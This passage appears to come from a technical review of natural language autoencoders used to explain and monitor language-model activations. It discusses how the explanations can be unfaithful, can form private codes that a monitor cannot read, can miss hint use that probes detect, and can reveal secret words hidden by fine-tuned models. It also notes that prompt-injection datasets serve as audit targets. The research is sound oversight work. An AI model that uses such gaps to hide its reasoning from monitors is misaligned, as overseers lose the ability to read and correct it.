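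Information about harm also bypasses the safety bit. When an operator fixes s at 1, the bit carries no information, yet the model still refuses 39% of unsafe prompts and fails to comply with only 4.8% of safe ones. By the same calculation as before, its refusals carry 0.14 bit about harm. The one-bit cap is correct for s, but it does not limit what the upper layers receive. When the encoder sets s to 1, it has classified the prompt as safe, but the rest of the model may still contain signs of harm.

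### Describing an activation in English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses text as its code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token in its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to recompute the vector. They train as follows:

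1. Another language model summarizes passages of text, focusing on what a model would need to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to compute the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbalizer then writes explanations of new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor comes close to the original vector, and a KL penalty helps to keep the text readable.
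3. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations to reduce its squared error.

The first step typically recovers 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs recovered 60–80%. Keeping explanations under 500 tokens rules out the useless solution of copying a longer context in full. But the reward does not depend on whether an explanation is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

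### Whether the right content gets through

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true accounts, each with up to eight rivals that altered one or two claims. A second language model tried to pick the true account after reading either the transcript or the explanation of one activation from the end of the conversation. The score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account. Since some rivals were easy to reject without any evidence, Denamganaï repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated

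gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

With the explanations, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. With the transcript, the gain was 99.7%, partly because a judge that had read the transcript selected the rivals. For Gemma-3-12B, explanations gave a gain of about 25%. The explanations were much better at identifying the conversation, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen when the rivals were accounts of other conversations. A linear probe on the activation gained only 17% on the altered accounts, so some details may have been missing from the activation, or hard to read from it, before the verbalizer wrote anything.

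In a second experiment, the explanation clearly lost information that a probe could read. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. Anyone who knows the correct answers can guess some of these cases. On a subset of general-knowledge questions where knowing the answers did not help, a linear probe on Qwen's activations had an AUROC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96). None of the 465 explanations of activations at that position mentioned a hint, and no monitor reading them gained more than 8%. Whether the hint changed the answer is a single bit, so lack of capacity cannot explain the loss. Explanations at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

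Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that some explanations became less useful even as reconstruction kept improving. Late in training, explanations revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. One possible reason is that squared error gives little weight to details that barely change the activation. Explanations could still make information easier to use. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified a writer's age group, historical period or native language more accurately from explanations of a few activations than from the original text.

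### Choosing which tokens to explain

Released verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so explaining a whole transcript takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations for four models to find where the useful ones occur. A judge decided whether each explanation was about the threat under investigation, such as an injected instruction or a hidden word. On three of the four datasets, only about 1% to 30% of positions had relevant explanations. In one collection of prompt injections, relevant explanations were 13 to 66 times as common inside the injected instruction as outside it.

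The researchers tried to predict the relevant positions from 13 signals, such as how uncertain the model was about the next token. A ranker that used only the structure of the chat, such as a token's author and position, beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers counted an audit as successful if it produced at least one relevant explanation. On three datasets, explaining the top 5% of positions kept at least 95.8% of the success rate of explaining them all, though random selection did just as well on one of the three. On the fourth dataset, where the evidence was more spread out, explaining the top 5% kept 81.3%.

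These figures measure relevance, so they count a relevant but false explanation as a success. The ranker was trained on labelled transcripts in which the threat always appeared in the same part of the conversation, so it might miss a threat that appeared elsewhere.

The same study gives good evidence that explanations can contain information that is not in the prompt. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, which the prompts did not contain. Explanations included the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must come from the weights, which is the case where an outside reader can learn more from the activations than from the text.

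### Whether the words mean what they appear to mean

Suppose a verbalizer always swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and its reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction and the number of bits would stay the same, but a human reader would draw the opposite conclusion. Denamganaï proves that any one-to-one relabelling of the explanations leaves both unchanged if the reconstructor reverses it, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, likewise argue that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe its role wrongly.

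Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that their NLAs relied mostly on ordinary meaning. But private codes can develop, as Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* by training small NLAs on artificial data with known content. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A reconstructor trained separately relied on it much less.

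False claims can also survive without any code. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and found that the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible explanations. This NLA recovered 68% of the variance, close to the 70% for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

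Developers can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones during the last 50 training steps, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward covers only claims that the language model can check against the text, but an auditor usually wants to know about reasoning that the text does not show.

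### Whether behaviour depends on the explanation

Safe Transformer's upper layers use the safety bit, but a model monitored with an NLA continues from its original activations and never receives the explanation. Even an accurate explanation may therefore describe something that does not affect the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this link by editing explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the explanation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They changed the explanation to describe a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were incoherent. Replacing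 the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at a different layer.

The successful edits show that the explanation captured something that influenced the rhyme. They do not validate the explanation's other claims, which included invented quotations. An auditor has to test each claim about the model's reasoning separately before relying on it.
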